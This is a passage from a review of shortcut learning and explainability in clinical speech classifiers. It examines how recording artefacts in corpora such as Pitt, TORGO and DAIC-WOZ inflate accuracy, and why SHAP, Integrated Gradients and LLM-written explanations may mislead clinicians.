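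Agreement between models doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because they can all learn the same one. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* (Coppock, Akman and colleagues, 2023) describes two contests to detect COVID-19, one from coughs and one from speech. Every recording with a sample rate below 12 kHz came from an infected person, because the organisers had changed both the survey and the recording rules partway through the collection. Most teams' models labelled all of these recordings as positive. When the organisers removed them from the test set, the average of the accuracies for infected and uninfected people fell from 73.8% to 68.6% for their own cough model, and from 72.1% to 70.9% for their speech model.

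### Alzheimer's disease from the silence between words

The best-known case in clinical speech involves the Pitt corpus. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used 255 picture descriptions by people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and 242 by controls. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. The researchers used the times in the manual transcripts to separate each recording into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. They then joined the silent stretches end to end, which removed most of the information about how long each pause lasted, and trained wav2vec 2.0 on the joined silence.

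The table shows the accuracy for the Pitt recordings, for Mandarin recordings of the same picture task, and for ADReSS, whose organisers had already removed noise and evened out the volume.

| Recordings | Everything | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, denoised and volume-normalised | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
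| Mandarin, denoised and volume-normalised | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% |

Cleaning the Mandarin recordings hardly changed the accuracy, so the procedure doesn't seem to remove signs of Alzheimer's disease. The drop from 97.2% to 82.0% on the Pitt recordings therefore comes mostly from losing a recording cue. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to background noise and other features of the recording environment, though they do not identify the source.

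They also trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech from the Pitt recordings. It predicted the participant's diagnosis correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, which could explain part of this accuracy, but the network had never trained on an interviewer's voice.

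The Pitt result makes it harder to interpret explanations of a model trained on the original recordings. A heat map that highlights the pauses may reflect background noise, which is also easiest to detect when nobody is talking. With a silent baseline, that noise is the only thing in a pause to which Integrated Gradients can assign credit. The map would look right to a neurologist, and it could correctly show which parts of the recording the model used, but the neurologist could still mistake the noise for a sign of the disorder.

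### Five corpora with the speech removed

Jouaiti and Ma looked for similar problems in five other corpora: the extended DAIC-WOZ interviews, TORGO, the Parkinson's corpora Neurovoz (112 Spanish speakers) and MDVR-KCL (37 English speakers, recorded on a smartphone), and UCLASS, which has 128 children and adults who stutter. For each corpus they trained boosted decision trees on three kinds of input: a set of 6,373 acoustic features, the 88 eGeMAPS features, and wav2vec 2.0 vectors.

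They repeated this with the full recording, with only its first second, and with only the stretches where a speech detector found no speech, using both raw and denoised audio each time. The first second is a useful test because it often contains no speech. The detector found none there in 85% of the TORGO recordings and 84% of the depression interviews, but in only 10% of the Neurovoz recordings.

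The table gives the F1 scores for wav2vec 2.0, with each class weighted by its size.

| Corpus | First second, raw | Full, raw | Silence, raw | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Extended DAIC-WOZ | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MDVR-KCL | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
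| UCLASS (recording site) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

UCLASS has no healthy speakers, so the classifier predicted whether a recording came from a clinic or from University College London, rather than a diagnosis. It scored 0.89 on silence, which shows that background sound can identify the site. If patients were recorded at one site and controls at the other, a classifier that identified the site would appear to detect the disorder.

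The results for the other corpora are mixed. Across all five corpora and three feature types, classifiers using only silence scored at least as high as those using the full recording in eight of 15 comparisons with raw audio, but in only three of 15 after denoising. On raw MDVR-KCL recordings, scores from silence were much lower with all three feature types, including 0.52 against 0.87 with the largest feature set. The Neurovoz team recorded everyone with the same equipment in the same environment. On that corpus, silence never scored higher than the full recording, although it came within 0.01 with both sets of named features.

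Equal scores are also weak evidence when both are low. Only 66 of the 275 depression interviews involve a depressed person, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. With the largest feature set, the model using full interviews scored 0.66 and the one using silence scored 0.67, so both may have learned nothing useful.

Small test sets also add uncertainty. Jouaiti and Ma held out about 20% of the speakers, or roughly seven people in MDVR-KCL. With the largest feature set, denoising raised the silence score for that corpus from 0.52 to 0.87, and chance seems a more likely reason than any information that denoising could add. TORGO has 15 speakers, so 20% is only three people, and one unusual voice or microphone position could change the score by a third, however many recordings those people made.

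*On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) had already given stronger evidence for the suspicion about TORGO. It tested seven types of classifier on each of 14 TORGO speakers in turn. Five of the seven did much better on the parts of the recordings without speech than on the parts with it. For example, a classifier on MFCCs rose from 60.0% to 88.9%, and a network on spectrograms rose from 71.1% to 100%. The two classifiers based on wav2vec 2.0 stayed between 55% and 60% either way, so the 0.90 that Jouaiti and Ma obtained with wav2vec 2.0 on silence may be partly due to the three speakers they tested on.

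Schu and colleagues also estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of the recordings. It averaged 2.1 decibels for controls and −4.0 for patients, so the noise in the patients' recordings was on average stronger than the speech. A quiet voice also lowers this ratio, so the gap alone does not prove that the recording conditions differed. The accuracy on stretches without speech is more direct evidence.

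### From loudness to formants in TORGO

Jouaiti and Ma's SHAP analysis of TORGO shows how an explanation can become more convincing without the problem going away. The loudness features that ranked highest in their eGeMAPS model could reflect the microphone or the recording level rather than the disorder, so they rescaled every recording to the same average strength:

new signal = old signal × target level / √(average of the squared samples)

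A model trained on the rescaled recordings scored 0.83, compared with 0.82 before. The two features with the largest SHAP values were now the relative variation of the third MFCC and that of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth, which shifts as the jaw and tongue move. Dysarthria often restricts these movements, so a speech therapist could easily accept the new chart as evidence that the model now relied on signs of the disorder instead of microphone differences.

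However, a classifier trained only on silence scored 0.92 after the same rescaling, and one trained on the first second scored 0.83, so volume was not the only cue outside the speech. Rescaling multiplies the voice and the background by the same factor, so a hum keeps its pitch and its strength relative to the voice. Rescaling can also create a new cue. If a patient speaks half as loudly as a control in the same room, rescaling doubles the background noise in the patient's recording relative to the control's.

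Such effects can change both of the new top features, despite their names. In eGeMAPS, relative variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A microphone that picks up some frequencies better than others shifts each MFCC by a roughly constant amount, which changes the mean but not the standard deviation. If the third MFCC has a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 5, its relative variation is 2.0. A microphone that lowers the mean to 4 raises the relative variation to 2.5 for the same speech.

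Noise can make formant estimates fluctuate because software calculates them from whatever sound is in the recording. If a speaker's first formant averages 500 Hz with a standard deviation of 150 Hz, its relative variation is 0.30. Noise that raises the standard deviation to 200 Hz would increase the relative variation to 0.40, even though the speaker's jaw moved the same way.

These calculations show only what could happen. The silence classifier is a different model from the one that SHAP explained, so its score of 0.92 proves that a recording cue was available, but not that the full-recording model used it. That model may have relied partly or even mainly on real formant movement. Jouaiti and Ma found that the most important features differed greatly between models trained on full recordings, their first seconds, and silence, which they interpret as a sign that the recording cues differed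 too. Correlated features could also produce some of these changes, and a model trained on silence could hardly rely on many of the same speech features as the others. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that their study does not identify the source of the cues.

### The interviewer's questions

Transcripts can contain shortcuts too. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained depression classifiers on transcripts of either the participant's answers or the questions from Ellie, the virtual interviewer. On the 35 evaluation interviews, a model that represents words and interviews as a network of linked nodes reached an F1 score of 0.85 with the answers and 0.88 with the questions, while a BERT-style model reached 0.72 with the answers and 0.84 with the questions.

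The first of these models gives each word a probability of belonging to a depressed person's interview, so Burdisso and colleagues could see which words it associated with depression. Those words were scattered throughout the participants' answers, but in Ellie's questions they clustered in the second half of the interview, around questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". Ellie's operator tended to ask these follow-up questions after participants had mentioned a diagnosis.

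Burdisso and colleagues then tested this explanation by giving the BERT-style model only half of Ellie's questions at a time. It still scored 0.84 with the second half, but 0.60 with the first. Unlike a fan, this cue is connected to depression. But it comes from the interviewer's reaction to something the participant has disclosed, so it would be useless for screening people who have no diagnosis or who talk to a different interviewer.

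*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to other data. On ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus of 116 people, a similar BERT-style model scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. But on the 47 held-out DAIC-WOZ test interviews, the BERT-style model did worse with the questions (0.53) than with the answers (0.68), while the node-based model did slightly better with the questions (0.62 against 0.59). Models can clearly use the shortcut, but how much it helps in DAIC-WOZ depends on the model and on which few dozen interviews are in the test set.

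### When attribution does expose a shortcut

SHAP has revealed unexpected behaviour in speech models outside medicine. In *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection*, Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021) applied a fast version of SHAP to two detectors of fake speech. In the recordings they show, one detector relied mainly on the speech and the other mainly on the stretches without speech. The researchers chose these recordings as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common the behaviour was. The finding fits earlier experiments in which the length of the silence helped to identify fake speech.

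A stronger test is to plant a shortcut on purpose and check whether the explanations reveal it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained sound classifiers on clips where the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they tested it on clips without the second sound, and in four of five cases it did significantly worse. For example, the average detection rate for the sound of liquid fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the clip had no female speech.

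Bolaños and colleagues then masked short segments to find those that most affected each prediction, and used audio-language models to describe them. The descriptions identified laughter, male speech and female speech (as "speaking"), but referred to the fourth shortcut, wind, only as "continuous sound". This failure matters for clinical recordings because a map over time can locate laughter, which occurs at particular moments, but not the hum of a room, which is present throughout.

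Results on images are more discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some models to rely on a small text tag and others to ignore it. They measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. For Integrated Gradients on hand X-rays, the average was 0.67 when the model relied on the tag and 0.46 when it didn't. On dog photographs, the averages were 0.79 and 0.77, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it.

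When the images did not contain the tag, the maps showed little sign of the model's fault. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend such models for use. Participants who saw attribution maps did not reliably reject the faulty models, even when warned about possible shortcuts. The study did not test SHAP or audio, but the same difficulty is likely with spectrograms, because few people would recognise a microphone's frequency response even if a map highlighted it perfectly.

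Comparing attributions with those from known cases seems to work better than inspecting them alone. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) examines classifiers that combine images and text. When a planted marker in the image drove the predictions, the image's average share of the attribution rose from 39.6% to 74.9%, and the method separated shortcut cases from reference inputs almost perfectly. A speech team could similarly compare SHAP values for healthy people recorded at two sites. If loudness raises the predicted risk at one site and lowers it at the other, the team has good reason to investigate, though it still won't know whether the sites differ in their microphones or their volunteers.

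### Experiments that can settle the suspicion

The easiest check is to train the same kind of classifier on the parts of the recordings without speech and test it on new speakers. A score well above chance shows that the corpus contains a cue outside the speech. To find out whether the original classifier uses that cue, a researcher can alter its input without retraining it, for example by adding background noise from patients' recordings to controls' recordings. If the classifier then labels many controls as having Parkinson's, but does not when equally loud noise comes from other controls' recordings, the noise is influencing its diagnosis.

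A score near chance on silence is less conclusive, because a microphone's frequency response alters the recorded voice but may leave little trace in the pauses. Differences in age or education also remain after noise removal.

Denoising the recordings doesn't always solve the problem, although it seems to have worked for Pitt. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) added a different background noise to each of four emotions in acted speech. A wav2vec 2.0 classifier trained on the result scored 82.5% on similar noisy recordings but 44.2% on clean ones, while a classifier trained and tested on clean speech scored 59.3%. They then cleaned the noisy recordings with a speech-enhancement network and trained a new classifier on them, which scored 76.1% on recordings cleaned in the same way. Since that is far above 59.3%, the cleaning must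 have left traces of the original noise or added artefacts that differed between the emotions.

Mixing the noises worked better. In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) had proposed adding noise from patients' recordings to controls' recordings and vice versa, so that noise no longer predicts the diagnosis. In the emotion experiment, Amiri and colleagues gave every recording the noise of all four classes, and the scores on noisy and clean recordings were almost equal, at 53.3% and 52.3%. That version used the exact noise they had added. When they had to estimate louder noise from the pauses, as a clinical team would, the two scores still differed by 12 points.

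It is better to avoid the difference when collecting the data, by recording patients and controls in the same room with the same equipment and matching them on anything else that affects the voice. For the British COVID-19 study *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results. Their classifier ranked infected people above uninfected ones 84.6% of the time. When they matched the two groups on age, gender and symptoms, this fell to 61.9%. Most participants had taken a test because they felt ill, so the classifier could do well by detecting symptoms that a questionnaire would have found more easily. Matching can only remove differences that someone has measured, so the recording environment may also contribute to the remaining 61.9%.

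Testing a classifier on other corpora can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to measure, because a cue specific to one hospital should fail elsewhere. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) trained Parkinson's classifiers on clean Spanish recordings and tested them on noisier ones from other speakers, then did the reverse. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average, with the largest drop, 32.4 points, in the classifier that used eGeMAPS features. Features with clinical names were therefore more sensitive to recording conditions than the unnamed vectors of self-supervised models.

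Such a fall doesn't prove that the classifier had learned a shortcut. Both sets of recordings include patients and controls, and noise can also hide real signs of the disease. Likewise, success on another corpus doesn't show that a cue is specific to the disorder in the label. When Kopar and colleagues applied their Parkinson's classifiers to a German group that included people with dementia, the classifiers gave similarly high probabilities to both conditions. Only a test that includes patients with other disorders can show whether a cue is specific.

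## Whether attributions make clinical sense and help clinicians

Researchers often check an explanation against what clinicians already know about the disorder. If SHAP ranks long pauses and a narrow vocabulary highest for a dementia classifier, the chart is plausible, because neurologists recognise both as signs of dementia. Many papers go further and treat the match as evidence that the classifier works for the right reasons. Step by step, the argument is:

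1. The attributions show which features the model relied on.
2. The features with the highest scores are known signs of the disorder.
3. A model that relied on a shortcut would be unlikely to produce such a list.
4. Therefore the model detects the disorder, and the explanation describes the model correctly.

*Cross-Lingual Multi-Granularity Framework for Interpretable Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis from Speech* (2025) reports that its model gave the most attention to held vowels, especially "a", and to the syllables "ta", "pa", "la" and "ka". Clinicians ask patients to hold vowels and repeat "pa-ta-ka", and the paper concludes that this match "validates both our methodology and existing diagnostic protocols". But "pataka" was also one of the model's top-ranked words, so the recordings must include that exercise. If held vowels and "pa-ta-ka" make up much of the recordings, highlighting sounds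 at random would produce a similar list.

The argument is also partly circular, because it assumes the attributions are faithful. If they are not, the list of features does not describe the model. A match with clinical knowledge cannot show that they are faithful, because clinical knowledge does not depend on the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that measures of plausibility penalise a faithful explanation when the model's workings do not match human knowledge. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) adds that people who judge explanations by eye are prone to confirmation bias.

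### Agreement across studies

The argument is much stronger when many studies agree. Shankar and colleagues report that seven of their 13 dementia studies found similar acoustic markers, including longer pauses and slower speech, although the studies used different explanation methods. Nine found similar language markers, such as a less varied vocabulary. Pause frequency and vocabulary variety also correlated with patients' scores on a short cognitive test. An error peculiar to SHAP should not recur with another method, and a noisy microphone in one clinic should not affect recordings from another. Shankar and colleagues are therefore more confident that the markers are real rather than artefacts of one dataset.

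That reasoning depends on independent recordings, and the review includes fewer of them than a reader would expect from its totals. Its text gives the number of studies that used ADReSS or ADReSSo (the data from the 2021 follow-up challenge) as six, but its table lists eight. A ninth used the Pitt corpus. All nine therefore took at least some recordings from DementiaBank, the collection that contains Pitt, and only four studies did not. So at least three of the seven studies behind the acoustic markers and at least five of the nine behind the language markers used DementiaBank.

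The SHAP studies overlap even more. The table lists eight, although the text gives the total as seven, and seven of the eight used DementiaBank recordings. Two of those seven also analysed other speakers, including one group of 758 people. The only SHAP study with entirely separate recordings used acoustic features from Italian and Spanish speakers, so it cannot confirm the findings about vocabulary. Different methods can agree on DementiaBank recordings because they all respond to the same quirk, such as the background noise in the Pitt corpus.

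*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* found the same overlap among deep-learning studies and calls it a risk of circular validation. The dysarthria studies it reviewed all used one corpus, UA-Speech, and both dementia studies used ADReSS. Of the 25 studies that the reviewers could assess for risk of bias, 23 had a high risk in how they evaluated their models, mostly because their test sets were small or unrepresentative. Six leaked information between training and test data.

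Few studies in either review tested whether their explanations were faithful. Shankar and colleagues found only one. Of the 30 deep-learning studies, six compared results across datasets and one compared highlighted moments with human annotations. Ten only compared their explanations with earlier literature, 12 did none of these checks, and the review leaves one unclassified. The reviewers looked for studies that removed the highlighted parts and measured the effect, but reported none.

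### Why a match is easy to find

Researchers usually choose features because the clinical literature mentions them, so almost any ranking of those features will look sensible. Suppose a model has 20 features and a neurologist would accept 12 of them as signs of dementia. If someone picked the top three at random, at least two would be acceptable 66% of the time.

This limits how much a reader can learn from a match. Suppose a sound model's chart has at least two acceptable features in its top three 90% of the time, and an unsound model's chart does so 66% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A match then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by only 0.90 / 0.66, or about 1.4. A reader who started at 50% should move to 58%. Matches from three independent sets of recordings would justify 72%, but three matches from the same speakers might justify little more than 58%.

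Spectrograms leave even more room for interpretation. The review of deep-learning studies describes one study of recovery after surgery in which the heat maps highlighted frequencies below 2 kHz, frequencies from 2 to 4 kHz, and pauses. The researchers linked these to formants, to harmonics and noise, and to breathiness. Because each region could be given a clinical meaning, it is hard to imagine a heat map that would have been evidence against the model.

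Shankar and colleagues note that some highlighted MFCC patterns have no clear clinical precedent and suggest that these may be new biomarkers, though they ask for further validation. But if researchers treat familiar features as confirmation of a model and unfamiliar ones as discoveries, no attribution result can show that the model is wrong.

Even a real sign of a disorder may not be specific to it. For *MindBridge* (2026), a tool for monitoring cognition, a psychiatry resident assessed 11 groups of speech features. The resident considered pauses and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) informative, but warned that depression can affect both. A dementia classifier whose attributions highlight long pauses could therefore be detecting depression.

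Researchers could test whether clinicians' judgments of plausibility are informative by showing them charts that explain either the real classifier or models trained on shuffled diagnoses, without saying which is which. If clinicians found both kinds equally convincing, their approval of the real classifier's charts would not be useful evidence.

### Comparing attributions with pathologists' ratings

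Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison between attributions and expert judgement. They recorded 314 Korean stroke patients with dysarthria and 59 healthy people repeating "pa", "ta", "ka" and "pataka" into a smartphone. Their network classified speech as normal, mild to moderate, or severe. Its inputs were 12 named measurements, the speaker's gender, and vectors with unnamed dimensions from a spectrogram network and wav2vec 2.0.

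They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to score how much each measurement contributed to a "severe" prediction, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. Measurements that scored 70 or more counted as "superior", those that scored 30 or less as "needs improvement", and the rest as "adequate". Three speech-language pathologists listened to the test recordings and rated six of the measurements using the same three categories. "Explanation accuracy" is the share of cases in which the score-based category matched the pathologists' category.

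| Measurement | Raw values | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable rate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average syllable length | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Syllable regularity | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Pause rate | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Average pause length | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Pause regularity | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| **Average** | **0.68** | **0.74** | **0.79** |

The raw-value column shows why agreement with the pathologists does not test faithfulness. Its categories come from the measurements alone, without the severity classifier, yet they match the pathologists 68% of the time. The pathologists rated the patient's speech, so a good measurement of that speech will tend to agree with them however the classifier uses it.

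The rescaling may remove even more information about the model. Kim and colleagues derived the 0–100 scale from the average attributions for normal and severe speech. If the severe average becomes 0 and the normal average becomes 100, then

score = 100 × (attribution − severe average) / (normal average − severe average)

In a linear model, each attribution is a coefficient times the measurement's distance from the background average. The coefficient and the background average both cancel, which leaves

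score = 100 × (patient's value − severe speakers' mean) / (normal speakers' mean − severe speakers' mean)

Suppose healthy people average six syllables per second, severe patients average two, and this patient produces five. In a linear model, the weight on syllable rate cancels out, so the score is 75 whether the model relies on that feature heavily or hardly at all. The cancellation would not be exact in Kim and colleagues' network, which is not linear, but the example shows that a score can agree with experts even when it gives no information about how much the model used a feature.

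The results also do not establish that Integrated Gradients is better than SHAP. Integrated Gradients' lead comes entirely from average pause length. On the other five measurements, SHAP averages 0.80 and Integrated Gradients 0.78.

All three pathologists gave the same rating in only 51% of cases, and Kim and colleagues scored the explanations on those cases alone. The figures of 74% and 79% therefore leave out the cases on which the pathologists disagreed. The healthy speakers also had a mean age of 22, compared with 56 for the patients, so some of what the scale treats as "superior" may just reflect youth.

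### Trust and better decisions

Explanations could still help clinicians, but there is little evidence of this for speech. None of the 30 deep-learning studies reported a formal evaluation of explanations by clinicians or other users, and 15 had only technical researchers as authors. Shankar and colleagues count three user studies among the 13 studies they reviewed, although they also state that 12 of the 13 did not involve end users in design or evaluation. In one of the user studies, medical professionals rated the explanations 3.96 out of 5 for interpretability and 3.70 for diagnostic usefulness. No study in that review reported results from real clinical use.

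*A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng and Chaspari, 2024) reports an experiment with ten participants. Nine were doctoral students, mostly in clinical psychology, so the results apply more to trainees than to practising clinicians. Each participant judged four DAIC-WOZ interviews. Three had only the audio and subtitles, three also saw the model's probability of depression, and four saw the probability with explanations. The explanations showed which utterances and parts of the spectrogram mattered most to the model's prediction. They were produced with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that generates coarse heat maps.

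The group with explanations reported the lowest workload but found the system hardest to use. They trusted it more than the group that saw only the probability did in the final survey, but less in the questions after each interview. With three or four people per group, either difference could be due to chance, and Feng and Chaspari ran no significance tests.

One participant said of the spectrogram, "I feel like that one I need so much knowledge to understand", and was also puzzled that the model gave a probability of about 0.65 while the interviewee was talking about something positive. Several participants saw the tool as a supplement to the standard diagnostic criteria, or as a way to help people without mental health training decide whom to refer.

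Feng and Chaspari asked participants whether each interviewee was depressed, but did not report how often the participants answered correctly. The model's output agreed with the depression score in all four interviews, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people notice when the model is wrong.

Higher trust can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 20 of 100 patients. With only its predictions, clinicians correct ten of those errors and wrongly overrule five of the 80 correct predictions, so they diagnose 85 patients correctly. With persuasive explanations, they would report more trust in the system but correct only two errors and overrule one correct prediction, so they would diagnose 81 patients correctly. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) considers the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue for a similar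 reason, because people who ask for an explanation want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

In other areas of medicine, researchers have compared clinicians' accuracy before and after AI support. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates such measurements from surveys that ask clinicians whether they think explanations would improve their accuracy. The speech studies described here report only opinions and ratings. A useful trial would compare predictions alone, predictions with real explanations and predictions with scrambled explanations. It would also include enough of the model's errors to test whether clinicians catch them.

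### Scoring phonemes instead of spectrogram cells

Adding up a heat map's scores within each phoneme, or individual speech sound, can make the map readable. Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) tried this on two detectors of synthetic speech in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*. Software labels each moment of the recording with its most likely phoneme and groups neighbouring moments that share a label. The method then combines the attributions within each group, and the final map marks the whole length of the highest-scored phonemes.

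In a deletion test on one detector, erasing the phonemes that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.001 for erasing the fragments ranked highest by the original map. Erasing random phonemes lowered it by 0.27, so most of the improvement came from removing complete sounds instead of scattered fragments. For the other detector, erasing the top phonemes lowered the probability by 0.10, and erasing random ones lowered it by 0.037. The phoneme scores therefore contain some information about the detectors, but much less than the comparison with the original maps suggests.

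The ranking also depends on how the software combines the scores. Suppose a "t" lasting 0.03 seconds has a total score of 0.06 and a vowel lasting 0.3 seconds has a total of 0.10. Summing the scores ranks the vowel first, but averaging them over time ranks the "t" first because its score per second is six times as high. Gupta and colleagues used averages for one detector and sums for the other, choosing whichever gave better deletion results.

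They suggest medical uses as future work, but patients' speech would be harder to process. The phoneme recogniser got 24.6% of phonemes wrong in ordinary speech and would probably make more mistakes with dysarthria, where blurred consonants are part of the disorder. If it labelled a patient's imprecise "t" as a "d", the explanation would name a sound the patient never intended. A recording of a held vowel has only one phoneme to score.

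### Language models that put the scores into words

*From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* uses a language model to turn the SHAP scores from a classifier of cognitive impairment into a paragraph that a doctor can read quickly. One stage interprets the SHAP scores for the words, another interprets measurements such as vocabulary variety, a third combines the two, and a fourth writes a short report. For one healthy speaker, the system cited "curtains" and "apron" as evidence of a rich vocabulary.

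Two primary care physicians reviewed the reports for 70 people without seeing the predictions or diagnoses. They agreed with each other in 98% of cases and found that the reports fitted the patients' language well. Five other clinicians gave the system an average usability score of 82 out of 100.

All 70 predictions were correct, so the study does not show how the reports read when the classifier is wrong. A fluent account of a healthy person's supposed symptoms could do real harm. The language model also received the transcript and the prediction at every stage, so it could have written a convincing report without using the SHAP scores. Shuffling the scores among the words and regenerating the reports would test this. The classifier also uses the sound of the voice and the speaker's age, but the reports cover only language, so a report would describe vocabulary and sentence structure even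 if the prediction depended mostly on age.

Studies outside medicine show that language models can make errors when they describe SHAP scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked such descriptions for errors in the value, direction and rank of features, using data on credit applicants and students. In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. One model always put the applicant's checking account first, whatever its SHAP rank. The study attributes these errors to the models' prior expectations and to a tendency to justify the decision.

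Both causes could affect clinical reports. Suppose a patient's lively pitch lowers her predicted probability of dementia by 0.03, but the classifier still predicts dementia. A language model that associates flat pitch with dementia might list her pitch among the symptoms. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) checks for such errors by extracting each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, comparing them with the SHAP table, and sending any mismatch back for correction. This can make the text faithful to the SHAP scores, but it does not check the scores against the classifier.

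Clinicians' approval of an explanation does not show that it reflects how the model made its prediction. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), eight speech-language pathologists rated a language model's explanations for ten people, but they could see each person's diagnosis and cognitive test score, so their ratings may partly reflect whether the explanations fitted a diagnosis they already knew. For *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), five neurologists reviewed generated explanations for 327 samples. One criterion was whether the explanation identified characteristics associated with cognitive decline, which it could do even if the model had used none of them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on people's explanations learns to produce plausible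 ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful to the model.

### Building the explanation into the model

Researchers can design a network to classify speech through named features instead of explaining a finished network. Zhong and colleagues did this for Parkinson's disease with 35 features, grouped into articulation, phonation, prosody and glottal features (which describe the airflow through the vocal folds). Their network turns each group into a vector. At each moment of the recording, a self-supervised speech model determines the four vectors' weights, and the classifier receives only the weighted average. The weights, which sum to 1, serve as the explanation.

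On PC-GITA, the network reached 77.9% accuracy, the same as the method it builds on. This was only slightly below the 79.4% reached by a corrected version of that method with less readable weights.

A feature group with a large weight can still have little influence, though. Suppose prosody has a weight of 0.6 and phonation 0.4, but before weighting, the prosody vector would add 0 to the output and the phonation vector would add 2. Prosody then contributes 0.6 × 0 = 0 and phonation contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, although a chart of the weights would put prosody first. If the final layer is linear, reporting these products instead of the weights would fix the problem and show whether each group pushes the output towards Parkinson's or away from it.

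The weights can also carry information from the raw audio. If the articulation vector always pushes towards Parkinson's and the prosody vector always pushes towards healthy, the speech model could detect a breathy voice and shift the weight to articulation. The explanation would then attribute the prediction to articulation when the evidence was breathiness. To test for this, a researcher could give the network one speaker's audio with another speaker's 35 features. If the prediction hardly changed, the named features would have little influence on it. Zhong and colleagues did not test their explanations this way or with clinicians, and they acknowledge that general practitioners and neurologists may not know the four categories.

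Wu and colleagues explain a severity rating by letting the clinician listen to the training recordings that most influenced it. This suits speech therapists' work better than a SHAP chart with labels such as "mfcc4_sma3_amean". But a clinician who hears two similar recordings still can't tell which similarity affected the rating, and it could be the microphone. Many severe test cases also had nearly the same top examples, so the explanations revealed little about individual patients. The classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of only 5.5% on mild dysarthria, and no clinicians evaluated the method.

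Researchers can also measure speech directly, without a classifier. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026) uses self-supervised models, without training them on disordered speech, to measure how distinct different kinds of speech sound remain in a person's voice. Across 3,374 speakers and 12 languages, ten of the 13 measures differed strongly between diagnostic groups. The resulting profiles distinguished Parkinson's disease from the other groups but did not distinguish cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke from one another. A clinician can read such a profile without SHAP or Integrated Gradients because there is no prediction to explain. The recordings came from 25 datasets, so differences in recording conditions could still account for some of the differences between groups. The paper calls for better harmonisation of the data and for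 clinical validation.
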